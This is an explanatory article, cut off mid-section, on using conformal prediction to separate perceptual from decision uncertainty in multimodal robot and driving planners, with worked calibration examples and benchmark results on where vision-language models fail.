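# Conformal prediction for separating perceptual from decision uncertainty in multimodal robot planning

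## What are perceptual and decision uncertainty, and why does one confidence score mix them?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a machine-learning model's raw scores into statements with a guaranteed error rate, such as a set of answers that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. Roboticists apply it to robots that plan with large pretrained models. These models, called multimodal planners, take camera images and a plain-language instruction and produce a plan or an action for the robot.

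A plan can fail because the model misread the scene, for example by missing or mislabelling an object, or because it chose badly in a scene it read correctly. Perceptual uncertainty is how likely the model is to have misread the scene, and decision uncertainty is how likely the chosen plan or action is to be wrong for the task or to break its rules. Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the two separately in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*. They point out that earlier methods returned one aggregate score, so engineers cannot tell which part to repair when a robot fails.

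### From camera image to plan

Bhatt and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters. It is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but its two-part design makes the problem easy to follow. A vision encoder, CLIP, turns the camera image into a vector (a long list of numbers). A language generator, Vicuna, takes that vector and the instruction and writes the plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

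At each step the generator computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Write $I$ for the image, $V(I)$ for the encoder's vector, $P$ for the instruction and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens of the plan $T$. The probability that the model attaches to the whole plan is then

$$p(T \mid I, P) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, V(I), P).$$

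This product is one form of raw confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own output before any check against how often the model is right. Bhatt and colleagues use another form: after the model writes a plan, they give it the driving rules, ask whether the plan satisfies them, and take the probability of the answer "yes". Both methods yield a single number between 0 and 1, and both use the image only through $V(I)$.

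### A hidden pedestrian and a missing traffic light

Two street scenes from the same paper show the difference. In one, a pedestrian stands in shadow, partly hidden from the camera. The driving rules require the car to wait whenever a pedestrian is present. A planner that misses the pedestrian will plan to drive on. That plan would be correct for an empty street, so the error is in how the planner perceived the scene.

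In the other scene, the system identifies a clearly visible truck and car with high certainty, but the instruction refers to a traffic light and the street has none. Even with a perfect vision encoder, the planner could still tell the car to wait for green and then turn. The car would then wait indefinitely, breaking a rule in Bhatt and colleagues' list that tells it to move forward where there is neither a stop sign nor a traffic light.

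Real outputs can be harder to sort. Bhatt and colleagues gave the untuned LLaVA a picture of a red light with pedestrians crossing and no stop sign, and told it to turn right at the stop sign. The model planned to pay attention to the stop sign and turn right. They describe this as ignoring the mismatch between picture and instruction, which would make it a bad decision. But the output would look the same if the encoder had wrongly signalled a stop sign or missed the pedestrians. The split between perceptual and decision uncertainty may not always be as clean as the two street scenes suggest.

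### How the two errors merge into one number

The two kinds of uncertainty begin to mix at the vector $V(I)$. If $V(I)$ contains no information about the pedestrian in the shadow, the generator can't get it elsewhere, because it never receives the pixels. The vector can carry traces of ambiguity, and the generator may produce less confident output in response, but the design doesn't mark any part of the vector as uncertain. Every token probability in the formula above is conditional on $V(I)$, whether or not it represents the scene correctly.

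A model can misread an image and then reason correctly from the misreading. *Do You See Me* (2025), a benchmark of visual perception, describes a model that was asked to count the black dots in certain boxes of a picture. It listed counts of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 2 and correctly added them to get 7, but the right answer was 4. A score for the arithmetic alone would have been high even though the answer was wrong.

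Token probabilities also depend on how ordinary a plan's wording is, as well as on whether the plan is correct, because training pushes the generator towards text that people would plausibly write. "Wait for the light to turn green, then turn right" is a very ordinary driving sentence, so its wording raises its probability. A correct plan that can be phrased in many equivalent ways has its probability split among those phrasings.

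Well-worded text can often be incorrect, as a navigation benchmark by Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *VLAN* shows. They had models write route guidance for different users, then scored each text for its similarity to a reference instruction and, separately, for whether it met every requirement, such as the correct side for passing an obstacle. On guidance for humanoid robots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher than the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B on similarity (0.781 versus 0.752) but much lower on strict correctness (0.275 versus 0.483). For wheelchair users, Idefics3-8B reached a similarity of 0.576 but met all the requirements in only 0.4% of cases. Hu and colleagues did not measure token probabilities, so similarity to a reference is a stand-in for fluency here, but the results still show the relevant gap between wording and correctness.

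Expectations about the world affect the generator's probabilities in the same way. A junction usually has a light, so a generator trained on many descriptions of junctions will give a light a fair probability whatever the encoder outputs. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) tests for this interference using pictures that contain an anomaly. Each question has one answer that matches the picture and three wrong answers that match common sense.

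A little probability shows what the single number leaves out. Let $s$ run over the scenes that might lie behind the image. The chance that the plan is right is

$$P(T \text{ right} \mid I) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid I)\, P(T \text{ right} \mid s).$$

When a planner uses a single reading $\hat{s}$ of the scene, its confidence is closer to $P(T \text{ right} \mid \hat{s})$. In the shadowed street, to use invented figures, there might be a 30% chance that the system has missed a pedestrian. The plan to drive on is right with probability 0.98 if the street is empty and wrong if it is not. The true chance that the plan is right is then 0.70 × 0.98, or about 0.69, but the raw confidence may be near 0.98 because it is conditional on the street being empty.

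Calibrating the score means correcting it until it matches the true frequency of success. The calibrated score for the shadowed street would be 0.69. For the street with no traffic light, suppose the reading is right with probability 0.98 and the plan, given a right reading, is right with probability 0.70. If a plan from a wrong reading again counts as a failure, the probability of success is 0.98 × 0.70, which is also about 0.69. Calibration has removed the overconfidence, but we still can't tell from the score whether to worry about the camera or the plan. KnowNo, a 2023 technique for robots that ask for help, avoids combining the two uncertainties by assuming that the scene is described correctly.

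Longer reasoning may not correct a model's misreading. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 125 types of interactive spatial puzzle, which the models solve by clicking and dragging on screenshots. They examined 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models whose full reasoning they could inspect, and traced each failure to one decisive wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. In 68% of the attempts, the belief appeared within the first two steps. Doubts about it appeared in the reasoning at least once in 89.4% of attempts, but the model had abandoned it by the end in only 7.5%. In 74%, the model supported something it already believed with a detail that the screenshot did not show. This share rose from 58% in the shortest quarter of the reasoning traces to 85% in the longest. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled the attempts, and an author who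 checked 50 of them agreed with 92% of the labels. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often reasoning rescues an attempt, but it suggests that a long and assured justification is poor evidence of a correct reading.

### Why the source of the error matters

The two errors call for different responses. When the robot in Bhatt and colleagues' system may have misread the scene, it looks again by turning its camera, switching to another camera, or waiting a moment and taking a new picture. The pedestrian may be in full view from a slightly different angle. New pictures won't help if the plan involves a traffic light and the street has none. In that case, the robot can ask the passenger what they meant or refuse to carry out the plan, and its developers can retrain the planner if it keeps producing such plans.

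Applying the wrong remedy wastes effort at best. If a robot's overall score is low because it can't clearly make out a pedestrian in shadow, asking about the route won't help it detect the pedestrian. Retraining can also go wrong, because when the system misses a person in an image, a plan to drive on can pass every rule check and enter the training data as a good example. Bhatt and colleagues therefore exclude images with uncertain readings from the data used to fine-tune the planner.

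Looking again has limits. Some of the *TuringSpace* puzzles show a new screenshot after every action, so the model gets repeated chances to correct itself. Even so, Ding and colleagues attributed 85 of 129 failures by the three strongest models on those puzzles to perception. A new image helps when it contains information that the old one lacked, but it helps much less when the model misreads that kind of image every time.

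### A different split: noise and missing knowledge

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long divided uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy or incomplete input, and no model could do better with the same input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model that more or better training could fill. The driving example shows that perceptual and decision uncertainty can each be aleatoric or epistemic.

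| | Noise or missing information (aleatoric) | Gap in the model's knowledge (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual uncertainty | A van hides the pedestrian completely, so the image holds no trace of them | The pedestrian is in full view, in a carnival costume unlike anything in the training images |
| Decision uncertainty | The passenger says "turn at the light" on a street without one, and could mean this corner or the next | The passenger's meaning is clear, but the model has not learned what the rules require where there is no light |

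The table also shows that remedies can differ within a row. A second look from another angle resolves the uncertainty about the pedestrian behind the van, but it does little for the costume, where the vision encoder needs better training. In the bottom row, asking the passenger settles which corner they meant, but their answer won't teach the model a general traffic rule. Textbooks often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, which is true for a single fixed image, but a robot can reduce its uncertainty about the pedestrian by moving and taking another picture.

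Neither division covers every source of uncertainty. *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models* calls the aleatoric and epistemic split insufficient for current models, because the prompt's phrasing and context also affect the output, and proposes separating those contributions as well. In the driving case, a planner might wait for the missing light under one wording of the request and detect its absence under another. If the street is unchanged, that variation would belong to decision uncertainty.

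### Where current models go wrong

The share of errors that comes from perception depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count as a perceptual error. The highest recent figure is 73% of wrong answers across 18 models, from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). This Google benchmark has 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning time helped far less on visual perception tasks than on text and symbolic tasks, as one would expect if the error occurs before reasoning starts.

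The 73% is a share of errors on a test built to find them. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the mix of errors reflects the weak spots of those models in May and June 2026. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and frontier models had made significant progress on the test in the six months before the launch, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The top five were less consistent, averaging 85.8% when a model had to be right on every one of four tries across four related prompts. The consistency figure is probably more informative for a robot that reads thousands of similar street scenes.

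Perception accounts for a smaller majority of failures in tests that involve more action. Ding and colleagues sorted 380 failures of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon by root cause and assigned 57.1% to perception, with the rest split between reasoning and interaction. None came from clicking in the wrong place. More reasoning helped some models on these puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% at its lowest effort setting to 74.4% at its highest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed near 30%. The contrast with Humanity's First Exam may arise because many of the puzzles require planning as well as sight. In *StateSight* (2026), a benchmark in which models reconstruct a spatial arrangement from a picture, the largest error category is also misperception or faulty reconstruction, ahead of wrong reasoning, though some errors combine types.

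None of these tests involves a robot. *VLAN* comes closer, with simulated routes through reconstructed streets and buildings. For each trajectory, Hu and colleagues cross-tabulated whether the model's written output named the correct category of obstacle and whether its predicted movements reached the goal without a collision. The success rates in the table match those of their drone task.

| Model (share of trajectories, %) | Obstacle right, action right | Obstacle wrong, action right | Obstacle right, action wrong | Obstacle wrong, action wrong |
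|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 23.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 39.7 | 12.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9 | 33.2 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5 | 37.6 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9 | 40.4 | 10.4 | 34.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.8 | 24.1 | 9.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 4.5 | 20.1 | 16.7 | 58.7 |

A single success rate would hide most of this. Idefics3-8B succeeds on about 55% of trajectories, but it misnames the obstacle in nearly three quarters of those successes. On 23.3% of trajectories, Qwen2.5-VL-3B names the obstacle correctly but still fails. In nearly all of its failed drone runs, the drone avoided collisions but never reached its destination, so "action wrong" here often means excessive caution.

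Hu and colleagues attach two caveats. When the model names the obstacle correctly but the action fails, the failure can't be attributed to planning alone, because the model may have misjudged where the obstacle was or failed to adapt to the particular user. When both the name and the action are wrong, the misreading may not have caused the failure. They ask readers to treat the cells as outcome categories and not as a causal breakdown, although they label the "obstacle right, action wrong" column a pure planning failure in their own caption.

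An appendix to the same paper goes further and cites that column as evidence that obstacle perception is not the limiting factor. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where models name the obstacle correctly on between 14.5% and 45.3% of trajectories. But naming the obstacle correctly makes little difference to success in the table. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeds on 64% of the trajectories where it names the obstacle correctly and 61% of those where it does not, and the gap is at most seven percentage points for any model. A likely reason is that the prompt for the drone task includes the obstacle's coordinates and the side on which to pass it, so a model can steer around an obstacle it has not recognised. A robot with only a camera would lack this information, so the table probably understates how much a misreading would harm its performance. The seven models are also small. On a subset of 200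 trajectories, Gemini 3.6 reached 90% on the drone task, against 68.5% for the best of the seven, but Hu and colleagues give no four-way breakdown for Gemini 3.6.

Cross-tabulation shows which errors occurred together, but finding the cause of a failure requires changing something and running the task again. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* for agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. They divide an agent's capabilities into perception, memory, planning and decision, and build an oracle, a source of correct outputs, for each. For example, an image-tagging model supplies the expected objects, and a route-finder with the full map supplies the expected path. When a run fails, their program finds each step at which a capability departed from its oracle, substitutes the oracle's output, and runs the rest of the task. If the run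 now succeeds, that error counts as a cause. If several errors qualify, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

Perception was the largest single category of failure for two of the three agents tested, with about 72 of 250 attributed failures for ApexNav and 75 of 245 for MGDM. Planning was the largest category for the third, Mem2Ego. The "decision" category in this scheme covers only whether the agent's next movement matches its own plan, so decision uncertainty in the broader sense includes both the planning and decision categories. Together these make up 45% to 55% of the failures, more than perception for every agent. Memory errors fit neither kind of uncertainty well.

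These proportions are not natural frequencies, because the program searches for instructions that make the agent fail. It also gives less weight to capabilities for which it has already found many failures, which pushes the categories towards equal size. If fixing either an early misreading or a later bad plan would have prevented the failure, the earliest-error rule attributes the failure entirely to the misreading.

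To check the oracles, Chen and colleagues substituted correct outputs in the failed runs, which repaired 84% to 86% of the failures they had attributed to perception and 95% to 97% of those attributed to decision. One would expect rates closer to 100%, because an error counts as a cause only if correcting it rescues the run. They attribute the lower rate for perception to early errors spreading into later steps. The method also depends on a simulator, where the true map is available and a failed run can restart from any point. A robot on a real street has no true map and cannot restart a failed run, so it has to judge its reading of the scene and its plan from its own scores, checked beforehand against examples with known answers.

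## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to set how badly an answer can score before the robot rules it out. The calibration set consists of examples that have known right answers and were not used in training. The answers that are not ruled out form a prediction set, which contains the right answer with a probability the engineers choose in advance. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model without retraining.

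### The procedure

KnowNo, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example. It has a language model propose four possible next actions for a robot, adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and records the model's raw confidence in each of the five. The nonconformity score is one minus that confidence, so it is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. The procedure then has four steps.

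1. For each of $N$ calibration examples, compute the nonconformity score of the right answer.
2. Choose an error rate $\varepsilon$, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage.
3. Sort the $N$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new input, score every possible answer and keep those that score $\hat{q}$ or less.

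Suppose there are 19 calibration examples, with these invented scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72, 0.91

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.72. The robot then keeps every answer to which the model gives a raw confidence of at least 0.28. If the model gives "wait" 0.55, "drive on" 0.30, "turn" 0.10 and "reverse" 0.05, the prediction set is "wait" and "drive on". If it gives "wait" 0.90, the set is "wait" alone. If no answer reaches 0.28, the set is empty.

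A very small calibration set gives no useful threshold. With eight examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores. It is then infinite by convention, and the robot keeps every answer. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method for autonomous systems, gives the minimum calibration set size as $N \geq (1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is nine examples for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

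### Why the right answer is usually in the set

The proof uses the ranks of the scores. Let $S_1, \dots, S_N$ be the calibration scores and $S_{N+1}$ the score of the right answer in a new case. The robot can't compute $S_{N+1}$ without knowing the right answer, but that answer is in the prediction set exactly when $S_{N+1} \leq \hat{q}$. Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal.

The new score and the 19 old ones make a list of 20, ordered from smallest to largest. If the new score is below the 18th smallest old score, at most 17 old scores are smaller, so it ranks 18th or earlier in the list. If it is above, at least 18 are smaller, so it ranks 19th or 20th. The right answer is therefore in the set exactly when its score is among the 18 smallest of the 20.

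The next step needs exchangeability, the assumption that one could shuffle the calibration examples and the new case without changing their joint distribution. If that holds, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The chance that it has one of the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. In general, writing $Y_{N+1}$ for the right answer and $C(X_{N+1})$ for the prediction set at the new input $X_{N+1}$,

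$$P(Y_{N+1} \in C(X_{N+1})) = \frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil}{N+1} \geq 1-\varepsilon.$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that this coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(N+1)$ when there are no ties, and that ties can only raise the coverage.

The argument also explains why the formula contains $N+1$ and not $N$. With ten calibration scores and a target of 90% coverage, the formula gives the tenth smallest score as the threshold. The new score is one of 11, so its chance of being at or below that threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. With $N$ in the formula, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, and the chance would be only 9/11, or about 82%.

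Exchangeability holds when all the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. It fails if engineers calibrate a car at midday and drive it at night. The right answers may then get worse scores, which would land in the top two ranks more than one time in ten. Remedies for such a distribution shift need further assumptions or fresh data.

Exchangeability can also fail because of how engineers use the data. A model usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, so a threshold computed on the training set would be too low. In a less obvious case, from an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an engineer computes a prediction set with each of two trained models and uses the set from the model with the lower error on the calibration set. The 90% guarantee no longer holds, because the calibration examples influenced the choice of model but the new case did not.

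### What "distribution-free" means

The guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs or scores, so statisticians call it distribution-free. It also holds when the calibration set is small or the model is inaccurate.

A bad model produces larger prediction sets. Suppose a planner assigns its confidences to five options at random, and one option is right. The set still includes the right option 90% of the time, because the threshold is set using the planner's own scores. The wrong options have the same distribution of scores, so each of them is also included 90% of the time, and the average set contains 4.5 of the five options. A robot that asks for help whenever more than one option remains would almost always ask.

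A model that puts nearly all its confidence on the right option would usually produce a single answer at the same coverage. Ren and colleagues cite a stronger result for their score: if the model's confidences equal the true probabilities, no other method with the same coverage has smaller sets on average. Coverage alone therefore doesn't measure how good a planner is, and comparisons between calibrated planners should look at the size of their sets.

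The guarantee also depends on what counts as an answer. If a planner's four proposals are all wrong, no selection from them can contain the right step. KnowNo's fifth option counts as the right answer in exactly those cases. If the set then includes that option, the person helping the robot supplies the missing step.

### Coverage on average

The probability in the proof is an average over draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Testing it requires repeatedly drawing a new calibration set and a new case, and recording each time whether the prediction set contains the right answer.

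Lindemann and colleagues simulated a robot that locates two targets with noisy sensors, and sought an error bound on the sensor readings that would hold 95% of the time. Over 500 repetitions, the bound held in 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. As the theory predicts, the size of the calibration set made little difference to how often the bound held on average.

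Robot makers, however, calibrate once and then use the same threshold for thousands of decisions, so they need to know how good that particular threshold is.

### Coverage with one calibration set

An unlucky calibration set may contain mostly easy examples. Its scores will be low, its threshold will be too strict, and the robot will drop the right answer too often for as long as it uses that threshold. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, the coverage that results from a randomly drawn calibration set follows a known distribution:

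$$P(Y_{N+1} \in C(X_{N+1}) \mid \text{calibration set}) \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; N+1-k).$$

The Beta distribution describes a random quantity between 0 and 1, which here is the coverage of the threshold. A threshold's coverage is the share of all possible scores that fall at or below it. If we compute this share for each of the $N$ calibration scores, the results are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, so its coverage is the $k$-th smallest of these $N$ shares. The $k$-th smallest of $N$ uniform random numbers has exactly this Beta distribution.

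With 19 calibration examples and a 90% target, true coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution across calibration sets. Its average is 90%, but about one calibration set in twelve gives a true coverage below 80%. The spread shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of calibration examples. With 400 examples and an 85% target, 95% of calibration sets give a true coverage between about 81% and 88%. Nearly half of all sets still fall short of 85%.

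Engineers can allow for an unrepresentative calibration set by calibrating at a stricter level than the coverage they need. Ren and colleagues use 400 calibration examples and choose the level so that, with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set, coverage is at least the target. Guaranteeing 0.85 coverage this way requires calibrating at about 0.89, so the threshold is the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, which the plain procedure would use. The higher threshold makes the prediction sets somewhat larger.

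A simpler formula avoids the Beta distribution but is more conservative. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that it is enough to lower the error rate by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a bad calibration set. For 400 examples and $\delta = 0.01$ this is 0.076, so the engineers would have to calibrate for about 0.93 coverage to promise 0.85.

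Both calculations need independent examples. Exchangeability was enough for average coverage, but not here, because exchangeable calibration scores might not approach their true distribution however many there are. For a robot, 400 frames from one drive provide much less information than 400 separate scenes.

### Coverage for one particular input

A 90% guarantee is an average over all scenes, so it may not hold for the kind of scene a passenger is in. If nine scenes in ten are in daylight, the prediction set could contain the right answer in every daylight scene and in no night scene, and coverage would still be 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall and for none under 25.

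Milder versions of this occur in real data. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) calibrated a network that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven classes. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was higher for ordinary moles and lower for the other six classes, including melanoma.

Barber and colleagues, crediting earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, explain that no informative method can guarantee coverage of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every input for every possible distribution. When the answer is a number, a method with this guarantee must produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. Vovk also shows that when the answers form a finite list, every answer, even an absurd one, must be in the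 set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With five options and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average set therefore has at least 4.5 members, which is no better than the planner that guesses at random.

The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook starts with any input $x$ and any answer $y$. It changes the data distribution slightly so that, with some tiny probability $\eta$, the distribution produces exactly the input $x$ with $y$ as its right answer. Under the changed distribution, $y$ is the right answer at $x$, so a method that guarantees coverage at every input must include it there with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. But the chance that a calibration set of $N$ examples contains any trace of the change is at most $N\eta$. Without such a trace, the method has the same calibration data to work from as under the original distribution, so there too it must include $y$ at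 $x$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-N\eta$. Since $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small, that probability must be at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The theorem's condition on inputs doesn't strictly hold for a robot, because a digital camera can produce only finitely many images. The limitation still matters in practice, because a robot almost never sees the same image twice, and a calibration set that doesn't include a given image provides no direct evidence about how the model scores on it.

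The natural compromise of requiring coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least, say, 10% of cases is nearly as hard to achieve. A crude way to get 95% coverage in all such subgroups is to aim for 99.5% overall, because even if all the misses fell in one subgroup, they would amount to only 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical answers, essentially no method can guarantee the same subgroup coverage with shorter intervals.

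Conformal prediction can also give a guarantee within groups that are defined beforehand. Engineers can sort the calibration examples into day and night scenes, compute a separate threshold for each, and obtain the full guarantee within both groups. Each group needs enough examples of its own, which is hardest to achieve for rare conditions, and Mehrtens and colleagues note that so much extra data might be better used to improve the model. Groups also help only with differences that someone anticipated, so separate thresholds for day and night give no guarantee specific to pedestrians in carnival costumes.

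### Confidence: the procedure in reverse

Instead of fixing $\varepsilon$ in advance, the engineers can find the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the prediction set contains only one answer. Vovk and his collaborators call one minus that value the confidence. Bhatt and colleagues base their perception score on the same idea.

The calculation uses a p-value for each possible answer $y$, which measures how ordinary its score $s(y)$ would be among the calibration scores:

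$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \geq s(y)}{N+1}.$$

The prediction set at error rate $\varepsilon$ contains every answer $y$ whose p-value $p(y)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ rises, answers drop out, lowest p-value first, and one answer is left when $\varepsilon$ reaches the second-largest p-value. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, therefore define confidence as one minus the second-largest p-value, and credibility as the largest p-value.

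In the example with 19 scores, "wait" has a nonconformity score of 0.45. Five calibration scores are at least that high, so its p-value is 6/20, or 0.30. "Drive on" has a score of 0.70 and a p-value of 3/20, or 0.15. "Turn" and "reverse" have p-values of 0.10 and 0.05. The robot would predict "wait" with a confidence of 0.85 and a credibility of 0.30. In the scene where the model gave "wait" a raw confidence of 0.90, the conformal confidence is 0.95 and the credibility is 0.75. With this calibration set, conformal confidence cannot exceed 0.95, because no p-value can be smaller than 1/20.

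High confidence means only that the alternative labels fit badly. The predicted label may also fit badly, which low credibility would show. Gammerman and Vovk give an example in which their classifier mistook a handwritten 6 for a 4 with 98.93% confidence. The credibility was only 1.43%, meaning that even the predicted label fit worse than nearly all the training examples. They suggest that the image was unusual. A robot that checked only confidence would have accepted the incorrect label.

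### Accepted and wrong

Suppose a robot accepts its top answer whenever the confidence is at least $t$, and otherwise stops or asks for help. If $t$ is fixed in advance, the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong is at most $1-t$:

- The robot accepts only if the second-largest p-value is at most $1-t$.
- If the accepted answer is wrong, the right answer is one of the others, so its p-value is also at most $1-t$.
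- By the ranking argument, the right answer has a p-value that low with probability at most $1-t$.

With $t = 0.95$, the robot will act on a wrong answer in at most 5% of all scenes. This bound, like the coverage guarantee it comes from, holds on average over calibration sets and scenes.

It doesn't follow that an answer accepted at 0.95 has a 95% chance of being right. The 5% counts wrong answers among all scenes, including those where the robot accepted nothing. To get the error rate among accepted answers, one has to divide by the share of scenes in which the robot accepts:

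$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{accepted and wrong})}{P(\text{accepted})} \leq \frac{1-t}{\text{share accepted}}.$$

If the robot accepts an answer half the time, up to 10% of its accepted answers can be wrong. If it accepts one time in ten, up to 50% can be wrong, and if it accepts one time in twenty, all of them can be wrong.

Half of the accepted answers can be wrong even when the guarantee holds. For example, a model might split its raw confidence between two possible answers at random, with every split equally likely. With a large calibration set, the p-values equal the raw confidences. The model reaches the 0.9 confidence needed for acceptance in 20% of cases, and half of those answers are wrong because it is guessing. Accepted wrong answers therefore make up 10% of all cases, which is the most the guarantee allows.

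Mehrtens and colleagues describe a still worse case for prediction sets at 90% coverage. A classifier with two possible answers could return both 90% of the time and only the wrong one the other 10%, so it would be wrong whenever it returned a single answer. Another classifier could return only the right answer 80% of the time, both answers 10% and only the wrong answer 10%, so about 11% of its single answers would be wrong. Both classifiers meet the same coverage guarantee despite these different error rates.

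With two possible answers, the error rate among single-answer sets can be calculated exactly. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, observe that a set with both answers is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so all other errors must come from single-answer sets. If the overall error rate is exactly $\varepsilon$, the error rate among single-answer sets is therefore $(\varepsilon - e)/s$, where $e$ is the share of empty sets and $s$ is the share of single-answer sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for this rate, so published error rates for accepted answers should be read with some care.

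Prediction sets with a single answer are usually right more often than the worst case allows. In the skin-lesion data, they contained the right class more often than the overall target required. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network rather than the conformal procedure, because the network's raw confidence already separated easy pictures from hard ones.

The error rate that matters depends on what happens when the robot declines to act. If stopping is safe, the share of all scenes in which the robot acts on a wrong answer is a reasonable measure of danger, and $1-t$ limits that share directly. If people will trust every action the robot takes, they need the error rate among accepted answers. For that purpose, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different method, selective classification, which sets the acceptance threshold so that accuracy among accepted answers reaches a target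 with high probability. This can need a lot of data, and on images of tumour tissue they could guarantee higher accuracies with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

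## How is the reading of a scene calibrated?

Bhatt and colleagues calibrate a robot's reading of a scene one object at a time, giving each object a perception score, $u_p$, between 0 and 1. They call it an uncertainty score, although a higher value means more certainty. They interpret it as a lower bound on the probability that the robot has read the image correctly, but their equations support a weaker claim about how often the robot accepts a wrong reading across many images.

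### Computing the score

The CLIP encoder's output vector contains no class probabilities, so Bhatt and colleagues add a trained projection head that converts the vector into softmax probabilities for $k$ object classes, such as stop signs, cars and pedestrians. The class with the highest probability is the system's reading. The language generator still receives the encoder's vector and does not use these probabilities.

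The calibration data are 542 labelled images from Carla, a driving simulator, in which 3,000 objects were classified. Each object's nonconformity score is one minus the probability that the head assigned to its true class. A probability density, $f_{nc}$, was then fitted to these scores.

Ordinary conformal prediction would turn a chosen error rate into a threshold $c^*$ and keep every class with a probability above $1-c^*$. Bhatt and colleagues run this in reverse. For a new object whose second-highest class probability is $v_{(2)}$, they set $c^* = 1 - v_{(2)}$. A class now stays in the prediction set only if its probability exceeds $v_{(2)}$, so the top class is the only one left. The perception score is the share of calibration scores below that threshold:

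$$u_p = \int_0^{c^*} f_{nc}(x)\,dx \approx \frac{\text{number of calibration scores} < c^*}{N}.$$

Suppose we reuse the 19 invented calibration scores from the earlier example, and the head gives a shape in the shadows probabilities of 0.60 for pedestrian, 0.30 for post and 0.10 for stop sign. The second-highest probability is 0.30, so $c^*$ is 0.70. Of the 19 scores, 17 are below 0.70, so $u_p$ is 17/19, or about 0.89. This is Vovk's confidence without the finite-sample correction, which would divide by 20 instead of 19 and give 0.85. With 3,000 scores the correction is negligible.

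Like Vovk's confidence, the score can be high even when the top class fits badly. Suppose the head assigns an unfamiliar object 0.35 for pedestrian and 0.05 for each of 13 other classes. Then $c^*$ is 0.95, all 19 calibration scores are below it, and $u_p$ is 1. Gammerman and Vovk's credibility would give some warning here, since it would be only 0.15, but Bhatt and colleagues' system has no equivalent check.

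### What the score says about one image

Bhatt and colleagues let the robot proceed when $u_p$ is at least 0.7, and describe this as requiring at least a 70% probability of correct visual interpretation. Their derivation concludes that

$$P(\text{top class is right}) \geq u_p.$$

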